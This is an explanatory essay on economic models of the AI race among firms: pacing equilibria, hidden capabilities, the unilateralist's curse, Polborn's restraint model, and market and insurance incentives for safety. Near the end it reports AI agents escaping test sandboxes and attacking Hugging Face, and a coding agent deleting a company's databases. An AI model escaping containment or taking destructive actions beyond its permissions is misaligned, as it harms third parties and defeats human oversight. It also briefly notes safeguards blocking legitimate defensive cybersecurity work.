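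These levels of trust are tiny because racing is so deadly in the example. With a 42 per cent yearly chance of disaster and a three-month delay, a firm would need 19 per cent trust to go first, rather than 6 per cent, which is still modest. Under the original assumptions and with the same delay, if two rational firms each gave the other an even chance of being rational, the probability that they would race forever would be at most 0.5 per cent. In the model, racing looks hard to sustain among firms that accept how dangerous it is, and most of the difficulty of ending a race comes from the possibility that a firm does not accept this.

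### Slowing down instead of stopping

The heads of AI firms have proposed less than a permanent stop. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can choose any speed from a complete pause to an all-out race, and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at its own steady pace, which is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no risk while the most advanced system stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that limit, disaster is possible, and the hazard may grow as the system gets further ahead. Pausing beyond the limit is still dangerous until safety research catches up.

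Suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's profits by 40 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 20 per cent, and that safety research can keep up with half of full speed. If both firms race instead of keeping to the safe pace, each gains an extra 10 percentage points of growth, which is half the difference between 40 and 20. If its rival is going to race anyway, a firm that also races gains an extra 20 points, half of 40. What happens depends on where the hazard lies relative to these two numbers. (Where the hazard changes during the race, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with a constant rate that would make racing equally attractive.)

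If the hazard is below 10 per cent, the firms race because even a joint slowdown would leave them worse off. If it is between 10 and 20 per cent, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each firm would be better off if both slowed down, but if one races, the other does best to race too. If the hazard is above 20 per cent, all-out racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival did not.

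Faster safety research makes cooperation easier. If safety research could keep up with a firm moving at 80 per cent of full speed, the firm would give up much less by pacing, and the two limits would fall to 4 and 8 per cent. A technology with a 9 per cent hazard would then move from the range where firms only race to the range where all-out racing is unstable.

In the middle range, firms can enforce the safe pace by threatening to race. Each firm keeps to that pace as long as the other does, and races forever if the other ever exceeds it. The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

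### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

A threat to race deters cheating only if rivals discover it in time. AI laboratories use new models internally before they release them, so a firm could keep its public products at the agreed pace while racing ahead in private. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it. Rivals see nothing until deployment, and by then the cheating firm has a lead they can never close if it keeps racing.

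When the hazard is in the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. The limit depends on how much the firms gain from cooperating. Take the same two firms, with safety research at half of full speed, a constant hazard and a discount rate of 25 per cent a year. Fudenberg and Koh's condition gives these limits:

| Hazard per year | Longest delay at which firms can sustain the safe pace |
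|---|---|
| 10.5% | 4 months |
| 11% | 8 months |
| 15% | 4 years |

A hidden lead of a few months therefore prevents cooperation only when the firms barely prefer pacing. But if profits, hazards and the discount rate were all ten times as high, the limits would be a tenth as long, and the four years would become about five months. AI firms' revenues have grown so quickly that the shorter figure may be the better guide.

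Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by having an outside evaluator such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, work inside each lab. This would shorten or remove the delay, but it would not guarantee a slowdown, because in this version of the model both firms racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay is.

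### Why the race can go on anyway

A firm in a stag hunt can understand the game perfectly and still race. In Ikaxas's example with a 20 per cent chance of doom, a firm that stops while its rival races gets −2.6, compared with −1.8 if it races too, and it can see that its rival is racing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, complains that people take racing as proof that speed must be in the firms' interest. Firms would also race if they were only afraid of each other.

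A firm's announcement that it is ready to stop gives its rival little assurance, because the rival knows that a firm secretly intending to race would say the same thing. Such a firm also benefits if its rival holds back, since it gets −1.0 from racing alone and −1.8 from racing against a rival. When several laboratories endorse a slower pace, each can sincerely agree and still have no better reason than before to expect the others to slow down.

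An action that costs a firm some profit is more convincing, and the loss can be small. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle-range example, a firm with a slight lead drops to the safe pace until its rival catches up. If the rival refuses to slow down, the leader goes back to racing and ends up with 0.3396 for every unit of initial profit, about 1.5 per cent less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing throughout. If the rival does slow down, the same formulas give the leader about 0.370, a gain of 7 per cent. The leader should therefore try if it thinks its rival is more than about 17 per cent likely to follow.

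That makes the persistence of racing harder to explain by fear alone. If a trial slowdown is cheap and reversible, firms that really were in this position might be expected to try one. In practice it may cost far more than 1.5 per cent, because investors could lose confidence and researchers could leave for a rival, and the model includes neither effect. The leading firms may also think the hazard is too low to justify slowing down, in which case they are not waiting for assurance.

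### Who would have to take part

The more rivals a firm has, the harder it is to trust them all to keep an agreement. If a firm is 90 per cent sure of each of four rivals, and their decisions are independent, it can be only 66 per cent sure of all four. With ten rivals, it can be only 35 per cent sure. That would be too low for the firm in Ikaxas's 20 per cent example if the payoffs stayed the same and a single defector could spoil the agreement.

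In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, only the most advanced system creates danger, so a firm that is well behind can stay outside an agreement for a time without making it less safe. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are a few months behind the leading closed ones, and many of them come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Followers who were four months behind and kept working at full speed would catch up in four months if the leaders stopped completely, or in eight if the leaders continued at half speed.

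A small group of American labs could therefore delay progress at the frontier on its own, but not for long. After that, its restraint would no longer slow the frontier unless the followers slowed down too. This can happen in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, where the follower races until it catches up and then both firms keep to the safe pace. But for a Chinese firm to slow down, it would have to fear the same disaster and believe the Americans' promises, and its government would have to let it.

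Open-weight models also make assurance harder. A company that has published a model can stop training new ones, but it cannot stop other people from building on the copies they have downloaded, so a promise from any one rival may not be enough to reassure other firms.

The four-month figure could also be too pessimistic. Latecomers borrow from the leaders' research, as Askell and her co-authors pointed out, so they would probably slow down somewhat if the leaders stopped producing new work. Restrictions on advanced chips would slow them further. Both would lengthen the period in which the leaders could pace themselves without outside help, though neither would make it permanent.

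If each firm near the front adds to the hazard, a firm that stops makes the race a little safer for those that remain. Fudenberg and Koh suspect this could encourage the others to race for longer, the opposite of the response that makes stopping safe in their main model.

### What a firm can prove about itself

In *Racing to Ruin*, news that a rival has stopped is always true and never in doubt. A real firm would find it hard to give its rivals that certainty. They can see when it releases a model, but if it releases nothing for a long time, it may have stopped or may be working in secret.

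Large data centres are difficult to hide. Their electricity use gives a rough idea of how much computing they do, but much less idea of what the computing is for. A lab that paused its research would probably use the spare capacity to serve customers, so its power consumption might hardly change. An observer would have to inspect the work itself to tell whether the research had paused.

An evaluator inside a lab could check which training runs were under way and test models before their release. The evaluator would still need to know about all the computers the lab used, including rented ones. New ideas are harder to monitor than training runs. A lab that kept to an agreed limit on computing power could spend the time inventing more efficient methods, then move ahead quickly when the limit expired. The evaluator would also need to tell rivals enough to reassure them without revealing the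 lab's commercial secrets, and competition law may restrict what rivals can share.

Ikaxas treats verification and assurance as the hard part of any agreement, since in a stag hunt a firm that is sure its rivals will cooperate has no reason to cheat. But an inspector can only report what a rival is doing now, and the rival's future choices depend on how dangerous it thinks AI is. If winning is worth 1 and doom is worth -9, a firm that puts the chance of doom at 20 per cent is in a stag hunt, while a competitor that puts it at 5 per cent is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race even if it is certain that everyone else has stopped.

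## The view that the least cautious firm sets the pace

Some writers argue that a firm that sees little danger and races whatever its rivals do sets the pace for everyone. Firms differ in how likely they think a catastrophe is and in how badly they want to win. Because safety work takes time, the firm that worries least can move fastest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which is mainly about the United States and China, says that those prepared to "throw safety out the window" may be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

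### How honest mistakes favour the boldest

The least cautious firm may simply be the most optimistic about the risk, rather than greedy or careless. When any member of a group can take an action alone, the member with the most optimistic view of it decides for all. Groups therefore take harmful actions too often, even if every member means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, illustrate this with Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits from England for hunting in 1859, thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

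Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse. The company that bids the most for an oil field is often the one whose geologists were too optimistic, so it tends to overpay.

Suppose that releasing a certain AI system would do net harm, with a true value to the world of −1. Each firm estimates that value with an independent error, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A firm releases the system only if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error greater than 1 and happens 16 per cent of the time. If five firms could release the system, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84⁵, or 42 per cent, so the chance that at least one releases it is 58 per cent. With ten firms, that chance rises to 82 per cent.

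The worse an action is, the fewer people it tempts, so the curse does most damage where the harm is real but small enough for an honest person to miss. If the true value were −2, the chance that at least one of five firms went ahead would be only 11 per cent.

By the same arithmetic, agreements that need every firm's consent are prone to fail. If a joint pause would truly be worth +1 but any one of five firms can block it by refusing, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one will mistakenly refuse.

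Firms that knew about the unilateralist's curse could correct for it by requiring a higher estimate of an action's value before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, when actions are as likely to be good as bad, each firm in a group of four should act only if its estimate is above 1. A harmful action worth −1 would then go ahead about 9 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent, while a good one worth +1 would still go ahead 94 per cent of the time. Alternatively, a majority vote among five firms would cut the chance of the harmful action from 58 to 3 per cent. Either remedy works only if every firm accepts it, and firms that are sure of their own judgment have the least reason to do so.

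The numbers also depend on the firms' errors being independent. Leading AI firms read the same research and hire from the same small group of people, so their errors probably overlap. If the errors were identical, the chance that at least one of five firms would release the harmful system would be 16 per cent, the same as for a single firm, and a vote would not reduce it.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly favour their advice. Much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents whose contemporaries disapproved, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to colleagues with the same access. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their work, relies on that admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of lone action better than its failures. The historical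 record is also a weaker guide to catastrophic risk because it contains only mistakes that humanity survived.

### Why careful firms match the boldest

The curse explains why somebody goes ahead, but not why more cautious firms follow. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, explains this with a model in which several firms develop versions of the same technology and each chooses how loosely to restrict it. Looser restrictions make the product stronger, but also bring it closer to an unknown level at which the technology causes a catastrophe. That level is the same for every firm, so if the least restricted system is safe, the others are too. The chance of catastrophe therefore depends only on the firm with the loosest restrictions.

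If no catastrophe happens, the firms compete for a prize. Call a firm's looseness x. Its chance of winning is x^α divided by the sum of x^α across all firms, where α measures how much a stronger product helps. Suppose there are two firms, α is 3, and one firm sets its x 20 per cent below its rival's. Its chance of winning falls from 50 to 34 per cent. If α is 30, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. The firm's caution makes nobody safer, because the looser rival still determines the danger. The careful firm can therefore improve its chance of winning, without adding any risk, by relaxing its restrictions to its rival's level.

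All firms end up at the same level, however much their attitudes to risk differ. Polborn describes each firm's attitude with a single number, π, which is the value it places on winning when a catastrophe counts as −1 and surviving without the prize counts as 0. Someone with a π of 0.2 would be just willing to play Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, if surviving meant winning. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, began with a π of zero. When he heard that a bomb might ignite the oceans, he thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of that happening. He later agreed to go ahead if the probability was below about three in a million.

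A common level of restraint lasts only if no firm wants to loosen its restrictions further. The firm with the highest π has the most to gain from doing so, so if that firm is content, the others are too. Polborn derives a condition that must hold for restraint to last:

(N − 1)/N² × π/(1 + π/N) × α ≤ ε

- N is the number of firms.
- π is the value of winning to the firm that values it most, where a catastrophe costs 1.
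- α is how strongly the contest favours the stronger product.
- ε is the survival elasticity, the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when restrictions loosen by 1 per cent. If loosening them by 1 per cent cuts that chance from 60 to 58.8 per cent, a fall of one-fiftieth, ε is 2.

The left side is what the boldest firm gains by loosening its restrictions slightly, relative to its stake in survival. The right side is the extra danger from doing so. If the left side is larger at every level of restraint, all firms drop their restrictions completely. Polborn shows that this happens whenever α is large enough, even if every firm values the prize far less than it fears the catastrophe.

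The condition does not include the other firms' values. Suppose α is 3 and the risk rises in proportion to looseness. Two very cautious firms, each with a π of 0.01, could hold the chance of catastrophe to 0.7 per cent. If a firm with a π of 0.5 replaces one of them, the lowest risk the pair can sustain is 23 per cent. The remaining cautious firm's π is still 0.01, but it now runs a technology about thirty times as likely to cause a disaster.

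Those figures describe the best available outcome. It is also always an equilibrium for all firms to drop every restriction, because a firm that stayed careful alone would fall behind its competitors without reducing the danger. Following the economist Jack Hirshleifer, Polborn thinks firms might naturally settle on the safest equilibrium, and notes that they would reach it if they moved one after another.

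The model may exaggerate how closely firms match each other, because in it they can loosen restrictions at no cost, while building stronger AI is expensive. Polborn accepts that if firms had to pay for greater strength, those that valued winning much less than the leader did might choose to stay behind. A cautious firm could then remain cautious, but it would have little influence over the total risk.

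### Whether more rivals make the race more dangerous

In Polborn's model, having more firms makes matters better, and two rivals are the worst case. The table shows the left side of his condition when the boldest firm has a π of 0.1. It also shows the lowest risk of catastrophe that firms can sustain if risk rises in proportion to looseness.

| Number of firms | Left side of the condition | Lowest risk if α is 3 | Lowest risk if α is 30 |
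|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.024α | 6.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.016α | 4.7% | 38% |
| 10 | 0.009α | 3.4% | 34% |

A firm that loosens its restrictions slightly gains less when it has many rivals, because a small advantage is less likely to beat all of them. Its loss in a catastrophe hardly changes, since the firm is ruined however many others are ruined with it. (Polborn's own formula gives lower risks for larger groups, 2.6 and 21 per cent with ten firms, because it rules out only small steps. A firm might also gain from one large step, and the table allows for that.)

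Other economists, including Polborn, reach the opposite conclusion. When he published a later paper with Wioletta Dziuda and Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda told UChicago Harris, "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes." In Gan's model, three racing labs run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Two labs would put only 11 per cent of their computing power into capability research and run a 53 per cent risk. With four or five labs, capability research takes all the computing power not reserved for safety, and the risk reaches 81 per cent.

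Part of the disagreement concerns resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool among the firms, so a new entrant leaves each of the others with less, and the firms respond by moving money from safety to speed. Polborn's 2025 model has no budget to divide, and a firm that chooses more safety gives up only some of its product's strength. Gan gives each new lab its own computing power, so the industry's total grows with each entrant. A start-up that hires researchers away from existing firms resembles the shared pool, while one that brings in new investors and builds new data centres is closer to Gan's case.

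The models also differ on whether the firms' systems share one flaw or can each cause a separate accident. Polborn assumes a shared flaw, so if each system carries a 10 per cent risk, five firms create the same 10 per cent risk as one. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident among five firms is 41 per cent.

In Gan's main version, adding labs does not change the industry's total danger if every lab works at a given pace. Each lab counts half of the danger it creates when there are two labs but only a fifth when there are five, so it has more reason to hurry. Gan also tries a version in which every lab carries a fixed danger of its own, and individual labs then behave somewhat more as Polborn would predict. On Gan's formula, a lab accepts another month's delay only if it removes about 7.5 per cent of hazard when there are two labs, 8.3 per cent when there are three,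 and 7.5 per cent when there are five. The pressure to race therefore eases a little beyond three labs. Total risk still rises with each added lab, up to five, because each brings its own danger. Gan calls this a numerical result that might not hold with other inputs.

Both kinds of danger seem possible in AI. Choi and colleagues note that most modern systems derive from a small set of foundation models, large general-purpose systems that developers adapt to many uses, and may inherit the same flaws. Polborn recalls a hydrogen bomb test that produced two and a half times the expected explosion because the designers shared the mistaken belief that one ingredient of the fuel was nearly inert. Stolen models and botched experiments, by contrast, are separate accidents, and the chance of one rises with the number of firms.

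In the model of Choi and colleagues, two firms are more likely to release their products too early when their risks are closely linked, for example by shared flaws. A firm gains from moving first only if its rival's product also turns out to be safe, and linked risks make it more likely that both are.

Polborn's comparison also assumes that adding firms leaves the highest π among them unchanged, whereas the unilateralist's curse suggests that a larger group will usually contain someone more extreme. Going from two firms to five lowers the risk in the table from 6.7 to 4.7 per cent when α is 3. If one of the three newcomers had a π of 0.2, the risk would instead rise to 8.8 per cent. For firms of the kind Polborn describes, who enters can matter more than how many enter, and a merger between two cautious firms would not restrain a reckless third.

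### Better us than them

If somebody will build dangerous AI anyway, a careful firm can argue that it should be the first to build it. Amodei made a version of this argument on CNN in September 2026, while proposing that the industry slow down. According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* (2026), he said that if development went too slowly, "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology", which would also make disaster likely.

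Whether the argument works depends on how much the careful firm speeds up everyone else. Suppose a bold firm working alone would run a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. A careful firm could build the same technology with a 10 per cent risk, but its entry makes the bold firm hurry, which raises the bold firm's risk to 25 per cent. If each is equally likely to finish first, and only the winner's system is dangerous, the average risk is 17.5 per cent and the careful firm has helped. If the careful firm has only a one-in-four chance of winning, the average is about 21 per cent and the world would have been safer without it. (The numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.)

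In Polborn's model the argument fails altogether. A careful firm that wants to win has to loosen its restrictions until they match those of the least cautious firm, which makes its system just as dangerous. To do any good, it needs a lead large enough to let it do more safety work than its rivals, or some other influence, such as safety research that they adopt. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after working on model training there and at OpenAI, thinks good intentions have not been enough. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic understands the stakes but is "locked in a race to get there first".

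Critics also object that any firm can make the same argument. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because he feared Google's control of advanced AI. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk launched xAI in 2023. The founders of each company presented it as a more responsible alternative, and each new company gave the existing ones another rival.

The unilateralist's curse suggests a reason to distrust such founders even when they are sincere. Suppose twenty people with the money and talent to start an AI laboratory each try to judge whether a new one would make the world safer. If the true value is −1 and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of them will mistakenly decide that it would. The people who start laboratories are disproportionately those who overestimated their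 own contribution. Those who judged otherwise stayed out, so a founder who looks only at other founders will find plenty of agreement.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat acted on similar reasoning. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany might already be working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which led to the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Bostrom and colleagues, who tell the story, think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak. His case shows how much the argument depends on a guess about a rival's progress, which is often what a firm knows least about.

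### How dangerous executives think AI is

AI company leaders have seldom given precise estimates of the risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a report that puts Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's probability of doom at 10 to 25 per cent. By September 2026 he had stopped offering a single figure. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*, published by IBTimes Australia, reports his explanation that a fixed percentage makes the danger sound like "a roll of the dice", when it depends on what companies and governments do. He thought the risk was very low if they chose well and possibly higher than the usual estimates if they did not. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent.

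Concern extends beyond AI companies. Polborn cites a 2023 survey at a Yale meeting of chief executives in which 42 per cent said that AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. The figure does not measure how likely they thought this was.

If the least cautious firm sets the pace, the lowest estimates of the risk matter most, and the people who hold them have less reason to publish them. Coxon offers some evidence about private opinion, though it is one former employee's impression. He wrote that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private, and that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". If he is right on both points, worried and unworried people work on the same technology, sometimes in the same company.

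### Leaders who think the benefits are worth the risk

A simpler explanation is that many leaders have weighed the danger and decided that AI is worth it. They may expect cures for diseases, longer lives and great wealth, and they may think catastrophe is unlikely. On this view they would build AI even if they had no rivals, so competition is not forcing them to take a risk that an agreement would let them avoid. If they are wrong, it is because they don't know what advanced AI will do, and better research on the danger would help more than a tax on the harm.

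In Polborn's terms, a leader with a π of 0.2 who thinks the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent, and who is otherwise sure to succeed, expects a payoff of 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.05, or 0.14. That is better than the zero he would get by never building the technology, but he might still think the present pace too fast. If a year of extra safety work cut the risk to 4 per cent, his expected payoff would rise to 0.152. He would therefore take the year unless waiting reduced that payoff by more than about 8 per cent, which it could easily do with a rival close behind.

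A belief in AI's benefits can therefore explain why firms build it without explaining why they build it so quickly. Amodei, for example, expects large benefits, but he wrote in a September 2026 essay that "we must slow the pace" of improvement.

This view may explain the speed of a more optimistic competitor. A firm that sees little danger is already going as fast as it wants to, so the coordination failure affects only the other firms, whose minimum speed depends on its pace. Promises from worried firms would not change its mind, but evidence of danger might. If the leader with a π of 0.2 raised his estimate of the risk from 5 to 20 per cent, his expected payoff would fall from 0.14 to −0.04, and he would prefer that nobody built the technology.

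## The view that markets already reward safety

Explanations that blame competition assume a firm can get ahead by neglecting safety. In most industries, a firm that sells dangerous products loses customers and pays damages, and some people think those forces are strong enough in AI too. David Sacks, who chairs the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, argued this in September 2026, the day after Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes at length, he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, since their firms led the field and needed nobody's permission. He also thought slowing down was in their commercial interest, because a damaging cyberattack by one of their products would expose them to huge claims and customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably.

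### How customers and insurers can punish carelessness

If customers know how dangerous a product is, they will pay less for it or buy a safer one. Askell and colleagues note that in the ideal case, where firms and customers have perfect information, a firm spends as much on product safety as is best for society. Customers can also learn from accidents after a product's release, so a firm that expects to deal with the same people for many years has reason to protect its reputation.

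Suppose an AI firm makes $10 billion a year in profit, and a visible accident would drive a fifth of its business to rivals for two years. The accident would cost it $4 billion. A precaution that cut the yearly chance of such an accident from 10 to 5 per cent would be worth $200 million a year. Competition strengthens this incentive, because a monopolist's customers could not switch to a rival.

Some failures of AI products are very visible. In April 2026, a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software by itself, deleted the production databases and backups of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that the newest surviving copy was three months old. The founder described the incident publicly, so any business choosing a coding agent afterward had reason to ask which ones were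 reliable.

Insurers can reward caution before anything goes wrong. If a firm has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a $400 million loss, an insurer that just breaks even will charge it $8 million. Halving the risk would save the firm $4 million a year in premiums. As *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes, insurers can also inspect their clients, enforce safety codes, pay for safety research and refuse to cover reckless firms. But insurance also creates moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. It reduces harm only if the insurer's pressure for caution outweighs that effect. (Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not finance the research.)

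People in AI firms also have motives besides profit. Askell and her co-authors think these mostly favour safety, so an analysis that assumes firms care only about money describes something close to the worst case.

### Accidents that leave nobody to punish the firm

The case that markets already reward safety is strongest when an accident harms a firm's own customers, who know which firm to blame and can take their business elsewhere. Economists call this a product accident, as distinct from a non-product accident, which harms strangers. A user whose coding agent wipes their database will probably look for another supplier, but may have no complaint if the agent does their work well and breaks into somebody else's computers along the way.

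Trout therefore expects insurers to add little to safety where accidents are small or harm customers. He expects them to add the most where accidents are catastrophic and harm strangers, because people are also most prone to misjudge those risks.

When accidents are rare, a firm's clean record is also weak evidence of its safety. If a careful firm has a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster each year and a careless one has a 1-in-100 chance, their chances of a clean record after five years are 99.5 per cent and 95 per cent. Customers who see two clean records learn almost nothing about which firm is safer. They also can't easily inspect the product. Askell and her co-authors compare advanced AI to aviation software, which passengers cannot evaluate, and add that even experts struggle to explain a neural network's decisions.

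If a disaster ruins every firm, customers cannot punish the one responsible by switching to a rival. The whole $4 billion penalty in the earlier example came from such switching.

A smaller accident could also hurt firms that had nothing to do with it. Trout warns of an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the American reactor accident of 1979, which would damage the reputation of the whole industry. If such an accident cost five equal firms a total of $50 billion through lost trust and new restrictions, the firm that caused it would bear only $10 billion. Safety research has a similar problem, because the firm that pays for a discovery shares the benefit with rivals that copy it.

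Private insurance is also poorly suited to shared disasters. Artzt and deVadoss explain in *Agentic AI and the law* that it relies on losses being largely independent, so that the premiums of many clients pay the claims of a few. An insurer with 10,000 clients, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million claim, expects to pay about $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will almost never pay more than $130 million. But if one flaw in a widely used AI model can hit every client at once, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then owe $10 billion. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error.

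Trout proposes a specialised insurer, ideally owned by the leading developers, to cover the catastrophes that ordinary policies leave out. Each developer would then have a financial interest in how carefully the others behaved. He does not expect such an insurer to appear unless the law requires developers to buy the cover.

### After the accidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that about 1,200 agents escaped and hundreds took part in the attack. If the market punishes accidents, this one should have been costly for OpenAI, because it was widely reported and the company admitted responsibility.

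ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and that OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models were involved. OpenAI reportedly did not know about the attack until Hugging Face had contained it. A firm that does not notice its own accident, or keeps quiet about it, may escape the market penalty.

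OpenAI did face some consequences. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked it for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences and for a full account of the attack. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and slowed other development. So an accident traceable to one firm slowed that firm down. This does not show that customers forced the pause, because OpenAI also had reason to fear regulators and another escape.

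There is little public evidence that customers or investors punished OpenAI for the attack. Its record revenue in the second quarter of 2026 came before the attack. Altman later postponed the company's share sale until the following year. The company cited safety concerns, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* suggests that OpenAI's growing losses may be part of the reason. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that agents had escaped their tests and attacked companies. None of these incidents caused reported damage, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, so they are weak evidence of how courts or customers would respond to a serious one.

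The attack also showed that customers can penalise caution. When Hugging Face needed an AI model to help it analyse the break-in, it could not use Anthropic's Claude models because their safeguards restrict cybersecurity work, so it used GLM, an open Chinese model. Safeguards that protect other people can make a product less useful to an honest buyer, who then chooses a rival without them.

Other firms soon had their own products to promote. Days after OpenAI's admission, dozens of companies led by the chipmaker Nvidia formed an alliance to build open-source tools for cyber defence. Many of them had just signed a letter urging the American government not to ban open-weight models. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, notes that such models especially worry safety advocates because users can sometimes remove the safeguards. Competition produced a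 quick response to the accident, but people disagree about whether that response makes another accident less likely.

Insurers began to change their policies in different directions. Since January 2026, the standard American form for general liability insurance has allowed insurers to exclude harm from generative AI. That change came before the summer's attacks, so it cannot be a response to them. Leading cyber insurers have confirmed that they cover security failures caused by AI, though often with a low limit. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million policy that pays only $500,000 on an AI claim.

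These cyber policies mainly protect the victim. According to *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Stewarts, a business attacked by someone else's agent may well be covered, but the developer's own cyber policy may not pay. A developer without insurance has to pay for the harm itself, up to the value of its assets. This gives it a reason to be careful, but no insurer inspects its work or charges it more for taking risks.

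Insurers may eventually do more to reward safety. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* reports that they are starting to distinguish AI under human supervision from AI that works alone, and that clients with poor controls may face higher premiums or lose cover. So far, insurers have few past claims on which to base their prices. Higher premiums would also fall first on businesses that use agents, and would affect developers only if those businesses began to demand safer models.

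### The charge that a slowdown protects the leaders

If the market already rewards safety, the leading firms' calls for a slower pace need another explanation. Their critics think the firms want protection from competition. The American Conservative calls Amodei's plan a cartel, an agreement among rivals to limit competition for their own profit. The magazine grants that he may have some good intentions but argues that his proposals would help established companies.

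Rules can cost a small firm far more, relative to its size, than a large one. A testing programme that costs $100 million a year would take 1 per cent of the revenue of a firm that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $200 million. A slowdown would also help leading firms that lose money, because they could spend less on training new models without fear that rivals would overtake them. The American Conservative compares Amodei's wish for outside evaluators with the old railway cartels, which lobbied for rates to be published so that no member could secretly undercut the others. It adds that METR, one of the evaluators he favours, has received money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

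Smaller developers have made similar complaints. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, says its model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, he argues that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian firm Cohere, says that a private slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of the few firms with the most computing power and money. Perplexity, another AI company, urges scepticism whenever a firm asks for regulation that protects its market position. Both these companies and the market leaders have commercial reasons for their positions.

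Some critics have no product to sell. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, warns that a freeze could leave smaller firms to choose between selling themselves to a leader and closing. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption from competition law "sure sounds like moat-digging", as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". (Whether firms need one is a separate legal question.)

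The complaint about locking in a lead applies best to a freeze on every firm, which would keep Bellamy's institute six months behind for as long as the freeze lasted. If only the leaders had to stop, the institute could catch up in about six months. Amodei has proposed slowing down rather than stopping, with regulation aimed at American frontier firms. That seems likely to hold back Anthropic more than its smaller rivals, though much would depend on how regulators defined the frontier and whether firms that caught up had to obey the same limits.

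### Telling the two motives apart

The leaders may instead want the relief from pressure to keep up that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe. Suppose several equal firms each spend 80 per cent of their budget on speed and 20 per cent on safety. If a rule made them all move to 60 and 40, each would have the same chance of winning as before and a lower chance of disaster. Every firm would gain without taking customers from smaller rivals.

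The cartel charge depends on much the same pressure. If the leading firms could save money by slowing down together, but each fears falling behind if it slows down alone, then competition is making them go faster than they would like. The American Conservative may be right about the firms' motives, but its argument does not support the claim that competition is harmless. The argument also does not show whether a slowdown would make AI safer or only make the firms richer.

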